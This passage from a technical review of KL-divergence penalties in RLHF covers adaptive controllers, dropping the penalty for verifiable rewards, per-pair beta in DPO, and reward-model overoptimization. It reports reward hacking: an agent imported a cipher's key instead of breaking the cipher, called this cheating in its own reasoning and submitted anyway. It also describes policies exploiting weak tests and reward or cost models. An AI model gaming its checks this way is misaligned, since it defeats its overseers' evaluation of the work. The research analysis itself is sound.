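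It does make a difference if the developers have another reason to keep β high, such as preserving variety in the responses. They might want β to be at least 1, with a ceiling δ on divergence in case training goes wrong. The proper objective is then E[r] − KL, subject to KL ≤ δ, and the total weight on divergence is 1 + λ, where λ is the ceiling's multiplier. In the three-response example, the policy settles at 0.77 nats when β = 1, so a ceiling of 1.5 nats has no effect and λ stays at 0.

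A controller with a *target* of 1.5 nats would lower β to about 0.66, moving the policy to that divergence. The probability of response C would rise from 0.59 to 0.83. C has the highest reward, but it was also the harmful response in the background section. Developers who think of the KL target as a safety margin may not expect the controller to use the whole margin every time.

### Targets out of reach

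The normal distribution has no maximum, so in that example a low enough β reaches any target. Real tasks, however, have a best response. In the three-response example, the best policy always answers C. The reference policy gives C a probability of 0.1, so the best policy's divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, the highest possible for any policy over these three responses.

With a target of 6 nats, the measured divergence is always more than 20% too low, so the controller lowers β by 2% after every batch. After 1,000 updates, β is about two billionths of its initial value. The constraint has no solution as an equality, but if it is treated as an inequality, it has no effect and the correct multiplier is 0. The dual update with a cut-off would lower β to 0 and keep it there.

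This can easily happen when responses are short. If the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and only one answer earns a reward, the best policy diverges from it by log 2, or 0.69 nats. The policy could not reach TRL's old default target of 6 nats, so the controller would slowly remove the penalty.

A tiny β does no further harm while the task stays the same, since the policy already behaves as if there were no penalty, but it can cause problems when the task changes. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. If a new reward model suddenly rewarded a large divergence, β would have to climb back from two billionths of its initial value at 2% per update, which would take about 1,020 updates. Control engineers call this *windup*. Under the ordinary dual update, a multiplier at 0 starts to rise at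 the first violation, and a minimum value for β would protect the controller in a similar way.

A target can also be too low. In theory, a large enough β can enforce any positive target, but noisy gradient steps might keep a real policy at least 0.5 nats from the reference policy, however large β is. With a target of 0.1 nats, the controller would then keep raising β without limit, and the reward would become negligible next to the penalty.

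Moskovitz and colleagues encountered unreachable limits on reward, though not on divergence. In one experiment, a search algorithm chose the limits during training and sometimes proposed combinations that the model could not achieve. Trying to meet them often took up most of the run, so the researchers capped each attempt at one eighth of the training steps.

### Setting the target

The controller finds a multiplier, but people still have to choose the target, and a sensible target depends on response length. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which tokens are independent and each adds its own share of the reward. The optimal policy then changes every token's distribution in the same way, so the total divergence is the divergence per token times the number of tokens. A target of 8 nats for Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations is 0.33 nats per token. A 240-token response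 would need a target of 80 nats to allow the same change per token, so a developer who kept the 8-nat target would allow only a tenth as much divergence per token.

Published targets also differ in whether they apply to the divergence per token or over a whole response. Moskovitz and colleagues used a target of 0.5 in a formula that computes the divergence per token.

Once β has settled, it roughly equals the amount that one more nat of KL divergence would add to the reward model's score. The controller doesn't measure the true quality of the responses, so β doesn't show whether they would also get better.

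## Fixed, adaptive or no KL penalty in later training

A developer can keep β constant, adjust it with a controller, or set it to zero, which removes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues used both a controller and constants in 2019, but developers have since moved away from the controller. Lambert describes a return to a small constant β and says that many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL term.

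Public code changed in the same way. TRL still had its KL controller in version 0.11.4 but has since deleted it. Open-instruct, another public training library, uses a constant β of 0.05 and adds the penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

With a constant β, developers lose the controller's main benefit, which was that runs with different seeds ended at the same KL divergence. Lambert notes that practitioners still monitor the divergence during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. They don't use it to adjust β.

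### Rewards that a program can check

The move to β = 0 came with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. The result replaces the reward model's score. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the other three has an advantage of −0.58.

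*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model of that name, describes such a recipe. The reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and tool use, with rewards that are either pass or fail. The developers removed the KL term from the algorithm they built on "to accelerate RL improvement". Their account of this stage includes no run with the penalty for comparison, so it documents a choice and a motive but not the size of the benefit. (The loss does contain a β, set to 2, but this is not a KL coefficient.)

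According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 also have no KL penalty and no reference policy. This saves the computation of running a second model over every sampled response. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a method for training agents that work through a computer's command line, also uses clipped PPO with no KL term. Its appendix derives the closed-form optimal policy but notes that the formula doesn't describe the method's own training. With β at zero, the exact optimum is a policy that always gives a top-scoring response. How far a real model drifts then depends on how it is trained and for how long.

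The most direct evidence of the penalty's downside comes from another command-line agent. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 13,565 tasks with no KL penalty (β = 0) and raised its score on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark from 49.4% to 65.6%. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out. He gives no figures for either effect.

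Ivison and colleagues' runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. They credit three other changes with improving stability: higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, larger groups of responses per prompt, and better infrastructure for the sandboxes in which the agent runs its commands. Reducing noise from the infrastructure could turn a collapse at 300 steps into a smooth run of 1,000. A developer with such problems can often find a remedy with fewer drawbacks than holding the model close to its starting point.

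### Drift from the sampling policy

Lambert argues that training now breaks when the policy being trained drifts from the policy that generated the responses. In large systems, one program generates text and another computes gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training is also often asynchronous, so the copy that generates text may be several updates old. Long tasks make this worse. He reports that in the Tmax runs, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. A penalty on distance from the reference policy is a poor remedy, because two copies of a model can both be close to the reference and still differ from each other.

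Newer recipes therefore leave out the tokens on which the two copies disagree. *GLM-5* divides the training program's probability for a token by the generating program's and drops the token if the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2, limits set by its β of 2. Ivison and colleagues instead drop a token if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. The two rules can drop different tokens. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 have a ratio of 3 but a difference of only 0.002, so only the ratio rule drops the token. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.65 have a ratio of 1.3 and a difference of 0.15, so only the difference rule drops it. The difference rule seems more sensible here, since tripling a tiny probability barely changes what the model writes.

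In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline collapsed without its KL penalty of 0.04 when the only reward came at the end of a task. Those models trained from scratch and had no reference policy, and the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. The result therefore supports Lambert's point about sampling drift, but it is not evidence against setting β = 0 for a penalty toward a reference policy. Zero is common with verifiable rewards but not universal. The same paper kept a small KL penalty of 0.001 when it trained language models on school mathematics with exact-match rewards.

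Reinforcement learning also restrains drift without any penalty, because the model learns from responses it already produces. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, this kind of training tends to find ones close to the original. In their experiments, divergence from the original model predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Lambert also shows an open-instruct run of about a million episodes without a KL penalty (β = 0), in which the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy.

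Dropping the penalty may still have a drawback. *GLM-5* warns that training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, and it adds a final stage to recover them. In this stage, checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, and each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the current model's. Averaged over the model's own responses, this is minus the KL divergence from the teacher. The final stage therefore pulls the model toward frozen earlier versions, with no competing reward.

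### Whether the argument extends to learned rewards

Lambert also argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The Tmax data give some reason for caution. Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, inspect the automatic checks for their original 14,601 tasks. It judged the checks too weak to enforce a correct solution in 76.4% of tasks and found that another 10.9% of tasks leaked the answer. It detected no problem in only 7.7%. These are a model's judgments, but using them to repair the tasks raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score after training from 59.8% to 65.6%.

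The trained model still cheated occasionally. On one benchmark task, it imported a cipher's internal key instead of breaking the cipher. Its reasoning described this as cheating, but it still submitted the answer, which scored 0.

Verifiable rewards can therefore be exploited too, but they are easier to fix, because a developer can read a weak test, see the gap and rewrite it. Fixing a reward model requires finding which responses it overrates, collecting new comparisons and retraining it, and the policy may then exploit other errors.

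Most of the argument for β = 0 therefore doesn't apply to helpfulness and safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. A policy can exploit a cost model in the same way, by learning to write harmful text that the cost model scores as harmless. Sampling drift also occurs with learned rewards and is a reason to add a restraint on updates, but that restraint doesn't make the reward model more reliable far from its training data.

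*GLM-5* describes a model trained with both learned and pass-or-fail rewards. Its general stage uses partly learned rewards to train qualities such as empathy and writing style. The report warns that conventional reward models are more susceptible to exploitation, so the developers combine them with fixed rules and with language models that write out evaluations. They also add expert human responses as examples of style, because optimisation on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. The description of this stage doesn't specify whether it has a KL penalty. The developers explicitly removed the penalty for training with pass-or-fail rewards, but that isn't a precedent for dropping it in safety training.

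Removing the penalty also affects how the policy changes with the Lagrange multiplier. In the three-response example from the background section, with β = 0, the best policy for a fixed λ always gives the harmful response C when λ is below 2/3 and always gives B when λ is above it, so the mean cost drops abruptly from +2 to −1. With β = 1, the cost falls gradually as λ rises. Real training never reaches these optima, so the drop would be less abrupt, but a gradual change makes the right multiplier easier to find.

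### Adapting β in direct preference optimization

Some researchers still adapt the coefficient, several of them in DPO, where the responses come from a fixed dataset. In DPO, β sets how closely the optimal policy follows the reference policy and also scales the gradient. Let M be how much more strongly, in nats, the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The gradient for a pair is then proportional to β·σ(−βM).

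| Margin M | Gradient factor at β = 0.1 | Gradient factor at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

In DPO, doubling β doubles the gradient from a pair the model has not yet learned to separate, but cuts the gradient by two thirds for a pair the model already separates well. Raising β can therefore speed up drift early in DPO training, whereas in PPO it is a safe way to reduce drift.

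Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, give every preference pair its own β. They call the method ε-DPO. For each pair, they estimate how models trained with a slightly lower or higher β would rate the two responses. This takes no extra training: pushing the model's token scores a little further from the reference model's imitates a lower β, and pulling them back imitates a higher one. The rule then works as follows:

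- if the preference for the chosen response grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets β/(1 + ε);
- if it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets β/(1 − ε);
- otherwise the pair keeps the current β.

The average β over the batch becomes the β for the next step. With the selected settings, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, each pair gets a β of about 0.0099, 0.01 or 0.0101. Even if every pair got the lower value at every step, β would take about 70 steps to halve. Pairs that are confusing for the model tend to get the higher value, which strengthens their gradient.

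Lee and colleagues tested the method on two instruction-tuned models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a baseline's. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for answer length. SimPO is an alternative to DPO that uses no reference model.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
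|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 22.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 17.2% |

The gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 6.1 points for Llama and 8.8 for Mistral. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, Llama scored 8.0 with either method. The gain over SimPO is much smaller, and SimPO scores higher on Arena-Hard with Mistral, so SimPO achieves a large part of the improvement over DPO without any reference penalty. Lee and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from earlier reports instead of running them again, and the table has no error bars.

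The paper's smaller experiment is a fairer comparison because it used the same settings for every method. The model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on human preference dialogues, with four initial values of β. The best ε-DPO model outperformed the best DPO model. ε-DPO also did better at equal divergence than TR-DPO, which periodically moves the reference policy toward the current one. These results are moderate evidence that adapting β per pair helps on chat benchmarks. They aren't evidence about safety, and the paper warns that safe use may need further measures.

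Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adapts β for whole batches with two loops. The fast loop multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H is the batch's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. At H = 0.5, β triples for that batch. The slow loop is close to the controller from 2019:

β ← β·exp(0.01·(KL − 0.04)/0.04)

The loop tracks a moving average of the KL and leaves β unchanged while that average is within 10% of the target. It keeps β between 0.05 and 2. If the average is twice the target, β rises by 1% per step. The paper's premise is that high β amplifies updates and causes drift, yet this loop raises β when drift is too large. Where this amplification dominates, raising β increases the drift further.

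DualLoop-DPO's reported gains are very large. Two judge models preferred it to DPO with a constant β in 86.3% of comparisons, to β-DPO (which adapts β per batch) in 77.6%, and to ε-DPO in 77.5%. But these results come from one seed, about 300 preference pairs and 120 training steps. The ε-DPO result also varied widely by judge, at 91.0% for one and 63.9% for the other. The constant β was 0.2, the largest of only three values tried, so a higher constant might have done better.

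The win rates are also hard to reconcile. In the search for the best constant, the β = 0.2 model beat the untrained model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that beats the β = 0.2 model 86.3% of the time should beat the untrained one about 98% of the time, but Chai measured 87.0%. The prompts differed and the judges may not follow the formula, but the gap suggests that the percentages overstate real differences in quality.

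On a set of safety prompts, the judges considered DualLoop-DPO's answer safer than the untrained model's in only 30.5% of comparisons. DualLoop-DPO still beat the other DPO models on these prompts, so the preference training itself seems to cause the damage, and better control of β reduced it but didn't remove it.

### Adapting the KL limit in PPO

*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) returns to PPO and starts from a failure of ordinary controllers. The divergence estimate for a batch can be negative, and a controller that treats this as too little drift loosens the penalty. In one of Maity's runs, the estimate rose from −0.09 at step 1,400 to +0.12 at step 1,450 and +2.89 at step 1,550, while the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. Between steps 1,450 and 1,550, a controller with the 2019 settings could have raised β about sevenfold, while one with TRL's old defaults on one process could have raised it by only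 29%.

SAFE leaves the weight λ on the penalty alone (this λ is an ordinary constant, not a multiplier) and moves the threshold τ at which the penalty starts:

penalty = λ·(KL − τ)²·max(0.5, 2/(H + 0.1)) when KL is above τ, and 0 otherwise

H is again the entropy. With a threshold τ of 0.3 and a smoothed divergence of 0.5, the penalty is 0.038λ at an entropy of 2 and 0.073λ at an entropy of 1, so the same drift brings a larger penalty when the model's output is becoming repetitive. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller sets τ between 0.1 and 0.6. It raises τ when the smoothed reward improves faster than the target of 0.001 per step and lowers it when the reward improves more slowly.

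That target is unreachable for most of a run. Over 2,000 steps it would require the reward to rise by 2, but the highest reward in the experiment was 0.748. The integral term adds up the shortfall and must end at its lower bound of −1, so it gradually tightens the limit almost regardless of what the policy does. Using the reward as the signal is also risky when the reward is learned, because the measured reward keeps rising during overoptimization and a controller of this kind would respond by allowing more drift.

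Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts. The middle column below shows an earlier version of SAFE with the same pair of value functions, but with a fixed KL threshold and no adjustment for entropy.

| Measure | PPO | Fixed threshold | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward over training | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Mean reward, last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
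| Reward drops above 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the value function's loss | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

The reported gain of 5% is an average over the whole run. By the end, SAFE led by only 0.4%, so its benefit was that it reached nearly the same reward more steadily. Its value function became less stable than PPO's. The paper's very small p-values come from comparing individual steps within training runs, which are not independent, so they are not evidence that another seed would give the same result. The paper also reports two different values for SAFE's mean divergence, 0.173 and −0.053. Maity acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the contributions of the value functions, the entropy adjustment and the PID controller, and he presents resistance to reward exploitation only as a hypothesis.

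## Reward-model overoptimization: KL budgets and limits on reward

A KL controller can hold a policy at a target divergence, but someone has to choose the target. A sensible target is low enough to avoid overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Using human raters to find where overoptimization begins is expensive, because they would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model in place of the raters.

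### True quality against divergence

Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the proxies while scoring its responses with the gold model. Gold scores took almost no effort to obtain, so the researchers could plot them throughout training.

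With PPO and no KL penalty, the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

gold score = d·(u − w·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

The constants u and w depend on the proxy. A higher u makes the score rise faster, and a higher w makes it start falling sooner. Larger proxies had a lower w but nearly the same u. The proxy's own score kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d.

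The invented values u = 1 and w = 0.4 show the shape of the curve:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 68% |
| 8 | 1.65 | 92% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 50 | 1.54 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 148 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is flat around its peak, so a KL target that is somewhat too low loses little of the gain. In this example, 8 nats gives 92% of the maximum gain at 40% of the peak's divergence. Under the formula, the gain falls to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak's divergence, whatever u and w are.

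The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the reward model. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Policy size seemed to matter much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at almost the same divergence as the smaller one, although Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

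Gao and colleagues also tried *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too tight for another. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, which is one argument for limiting the reward itself.

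Later work has found similar patterns with other judges and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive an upper bound on true performance for a given KL budget, and their law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. All three papers use a model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another source of error, because human labels can differ from what people really want.

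### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different strengths in one experiment, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than the run without one, but the same gold score. The extra proxy reward apparently came from the proxy reward model's errors.

The penalty thus changed how far the policy moved along the curve but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, though they warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds generally, training with a controller that targets 20 nats produces no better a model than training without a penalty and stopping at 20 nats.

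The controller still makes the length of training matter less. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for twice as long as necessary would take the policy from 20 nats to 80 and, in the example above, lower the gold score from 1.79 to 1.11. A working controller would keep the policy near 20 nats however long training lasted.

Raising the curve requires a better reward model or replacing the reward model at intervals. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of replacing it during training, assuming that each new model has the same u and w and that the distances d from successive stages add up. With k reward models used in turn, the gold score increases by w·d·log k. Four models would raise the example's score at 20 nats from 1.79 to 4.27. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become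 too short.

### Rare responses with extreme scores

A KL budget is meant to protect true quality, on the assumption that a policy that stays close to the reference model can't do much damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. Whether the protection fails depends on how common extreme errors are.

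A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that, under the reference policy, one response in t³ has an error above t, so one in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A policy that produced one of these rare responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the reference policy, would raise the mean proxy reward by at least 10 while diverging from the reference policy by only 0.02 nats. If it instead produced responses with errors above a million, one time in 100,000, the mean would still rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats.

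If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues prove that there is no such limit when rewards are heavy-tailed. For any mean reward and any positive divergence, some policy reaches that mean within that divergence. Nearly all of its responses are the same as the original model's, so it may be no better. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

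The result is much better if quality and error are *light-tailed* and independent. In the simplest case, both are normal with a variance of 1, and half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true quality. At 8 nats, the best policy gains 5.66 in proxy reward and 2.83 in true quality. True quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Most score distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, but a real policy does not write random text. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model overrated. If Llama produced the best one 1% of the time, its divergence from the original would be 13.35 nats and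 its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so extreme errors may still exist.

These measurements leave the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses. For middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores above 5 is then over 10,000 times as likely to be an overrated middling response as an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back toward zero, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of quality and its errors are not heavy-tailed.

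Kwa and colleagues also consider adaptive KL controllers. They prove that if errors are heavy-tailed and a controller holds the divergence at a finite target, the gain in true quality is bounded, and they think it is likely to be near zero. At a fixed divergence, the most efficient way to increase reward is to make the rare overrated responses more extreme. Making ordinary responses worse leaves more of the divergence available for this. With a constant β, reward and divergence can both keep growing, so quality could grow too. This part of the argument rests on a toy model, but it suggests that a KL target can be worse than a fixed penalty when the reward has no upper bound. A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure.

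### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues limit the reward instead of the KL divergence. They train the policy until each reward model's score reaches its *proxy point*, the value beyond which higher scores go with lower quality, and then hold the score there.

They tested this on GPT-2 and DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations split into about 35,000 training examples. The model takes up to five turns of a conversation as input and writes the next one. It receives two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the words match those of the real next turn, with credit for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns the response to the same category as the real turn, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

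Moskovitz and colleagues used other automatic metrics as the ground truth. Three measure overlap with the real response (SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2), and three measure variety and length. The researchers scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the two groups to get the evaluation score. They say they chose these metrics because overoptimization occurs with them, and that they did not try to model human preferences.

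To find the proxy points, they trained PPO on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, using five seeds for each reward. With both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then combined the data from all ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together, and took its highest point. The thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

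Quality on the joint surface peaked at different reward values from those found by training on each reward alone. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so a run on METEOR alone shows how quality varies along only one path across the surface. Suppose, for example, that quality is 3a + 3b − a² − b² − ab for two rewards a and b, and that training on either reward raises the other half as fast. Quality then peaks at a = 1.29 when training on a alone, and at b = 1.29 when training on b alone. Setting both thresholds to 1.29 gives a quality of 2.76, but the optimum is at a = b = 1, where quality is 3. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments, thresholds from the joint surface also worked better than those from the separate curves.

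### Four ways to use the thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues built four methods around these thresholds (θ). Three use Lagrange multipliers on the rewards. The fourth, PPO-SAT, uses fixed weights (α) and penalises the squared distance from each threshold.

| Method | Objective to maximise | Constraint | Range of the multiplier | Once a reward passes its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | −Σ αᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ)² | None on rewards | No multiplier on rewards | The squared penalty pulls the reward back |
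| μ-PPO | −KL(π‖π_ref) | Each reward at least θ | 0 to 1 | The multiplier falls, but the reward may keep rising |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at most θ; limited KL | 0 to 1, against the reward | The multiplier grows and opposes the objective |
| ξ-PPO | −KL(π‖π_ref) | Each reward equal to θ | −1 to 1 | The multiplier can turn negative and push the reward down |

All-PPO looks closest to the original idea of maximising each reward up to a point, but its objective conflicts with its constraints. The objective always increases with reward, so the multiplier has to cancel that incentive exactly at the threshold.

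μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual roles of reward and divergence by minimising divergence from the reference policy subject to constraints on reward. Many policies have a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, and minimising the divergence selects the one that changes the original model least. Without the constraints, the optimal solution would be to leave the model unchanged.

With a single reward, this reversal does not change the form of the optimal policy. The reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward still reaches a given mean reward at the lowest divergence. In the three-response example from the background section, requiring a mean reward of 2.00 selects the same policy as limiting the divergence to 0.77 nats. However, the two limits require different measurements beforehand and respond differently when training is inefficient. A policy that drifts without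 gaining reward uses up a KL budget but gets no closer to a reward threshold. With two or more rewards, the multipliers also set the balance between them, which a single KL target cannot do.

The reversed objective would be dangerous with an unbounded, heavy-tailed reward. It minimizes the divergence needed to reach a given mean reward, and by Kwa and colleagues' theorem, a few vastly overrated responses can raise the mean to that level with very little divergence. The problem could not arise in this experiment because METEOR and intent scores cannot exceed 1. A learned reward model has no such ceiling unless the developers add one. They could reduce the danger by capping each response's score, but not by limiting the average.

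### Keeping the multipliers in bounds

Noisy updates can drive a multiplier to extreme values, so Moskovitz and colleagues keep an unrestricted variable and pass it through a squashing function f. For inequality constraints f is the sigmoid, and for equality constraints it is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. The policy then trains on a mixture of advantages. For N rewards with variables ξ₁ to ξ_N, the mixture is

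A = (N − Σ f(ξᵢ))·A_KL + Σ f(ξᵢ)·Aᵢ

where A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference policy and Aᵢ is the advantage for reward i. If the squashed multipliers for METEOR and intent are 0.9 and 0.2, the weights are 0.9 on METEOR, 0.2 on intent and 0.9 on closeness. If METEOR then exceeds its threshold for some time and its multiplier falls to −0.3, the weight on closeness rises to 2.1.

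The bound limits the reward's weight, not its ratio to the KL term's weight. With one reward, a multiplier of 0.9 weights the reward 9 times as heavily as the KL term, and 0.99 weights it 99 times as heavily. The lowest multiplier, −1, gives the reward a weight of −1 and the KL term a weight of 2. ξ-PPO can therefore push a reward up much harder than it can push it down, although the stronger pull toward the reference policy usually lowers the reward as well.

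Squashing makes a multiplier near its bound slow to come back. The slope of tanh is 1 at ξ = 0 but only about 0.01 at ξ = 3, where the squashed multiplier is 0.995. The update to ξ is multiplied by this slope, so the same violation moves ξ about a hundredth as far at ξ = 3 as at ξ = 0. Moskovitz and colleagues noticed that multipliers could become "overly sticky" and stay high for too long after the policy had satisfied a constraint. They reduced this effect by using little or no momentum in the optimiser, since momentum keeps a variable moving in its old direction.

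Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, had the same difficulty when reimplementing ξ-PPO. They used large batches and few training steps, and the tanh function slowed the optimisation. A simpler alternative is to clip the multiplier to between −1 and 1, which leaves updates within that range at full size. With a step size of 0.1, a multiplier at 1 would fall to 0.98 after one batch in which the reward exceeded its threshold by 0.2. With tanh, the same batch would move ξ from 3 to 2.9998 and leave the multiplier practically unchanged. Clipping permits larger swings from batch to batch, so it is not obviously better when measurements are noisy.

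Early in training, the value function's predictions are too inaccurate to show whether the policy satisfies a constraint, so Moskovitz and colleagues also changed the multiplier update to compute the violation from the rewards that responses actually received.

### Results on the dialogue task

Each standard run had 128,000 training steps (100 updates of 1,280 steps), and each method used five seeds. The researchers needed ten runs to find the proxy points, so to keep the comparison fair they also tried ten sets of reward weights for PPO and PPO-SAT and kept the best.

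μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Both also did what their constraints required. ξ-PPO brought the two rewards approximately to their thresholds. μ-PPO reached the thresholds but let the intent score continue upward, which may explain why it finished second. All-PPO kept the rewards below their thresholds but scored lower than both. Its multipliers swung more widely, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between its objective and its constraints.

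The paper prints the responses of each method to three randomly chosen prompts, which give an idea of the size of the differences. These are the averages:

| Method | METEOR | Intent matches | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.22 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 |
| PPO-SAT | 0.19 | 2 of 3 | 0.61 |
| All-PPO | 0.22 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 |
| μ-PPO | 0.22 | 1 of 3 | 0.66 |
| ξ-PPO | 0.22 | 1 of 3 | 0.68 |

Three prompts are too few to rank the methods, but the sample outputs show that the evaluation score is a poor measure of quality. In one conversation, a patient describes a sore throat and a headache, and the doctor offers an examination. PPO-SAT continued with "What is your name? Moth Moth" and scored 0.60. ξ-PPO asked about the patient's condition and whether there was any fever, then answered "No" itself, and scored 0.70. The scores differ by only 0.10, although one reply is nonsense and the other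 is nearly sensible, so a human reader could easily fail to notice the 0.05 difference between ξ-PPO and PPO in the table.

The thresholds clearly mattered. Lowering both by 10% made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower score. Raising both by 10% made the policy keep optimizing the rewards past their useful range instead of the KL objective, and it ended up worse. These were large changes, however. For intent, 10% is about 0.05, which is half the range of the scores (roughly 0.42 to 0.52), so the test doesn't show how much a smaller error in the proxy points would matter.

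Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that ξ-PPO gains from adjusting the weights while the policy learns. PPO-SAT partly supports this, since it aims for the same thresholds with fixed weights and did worse. But it also has a different objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adaptive weights and how much from making closeness the goal. Running ξ-PPO with the multipliers frozen at their final values would have separated the two effects.

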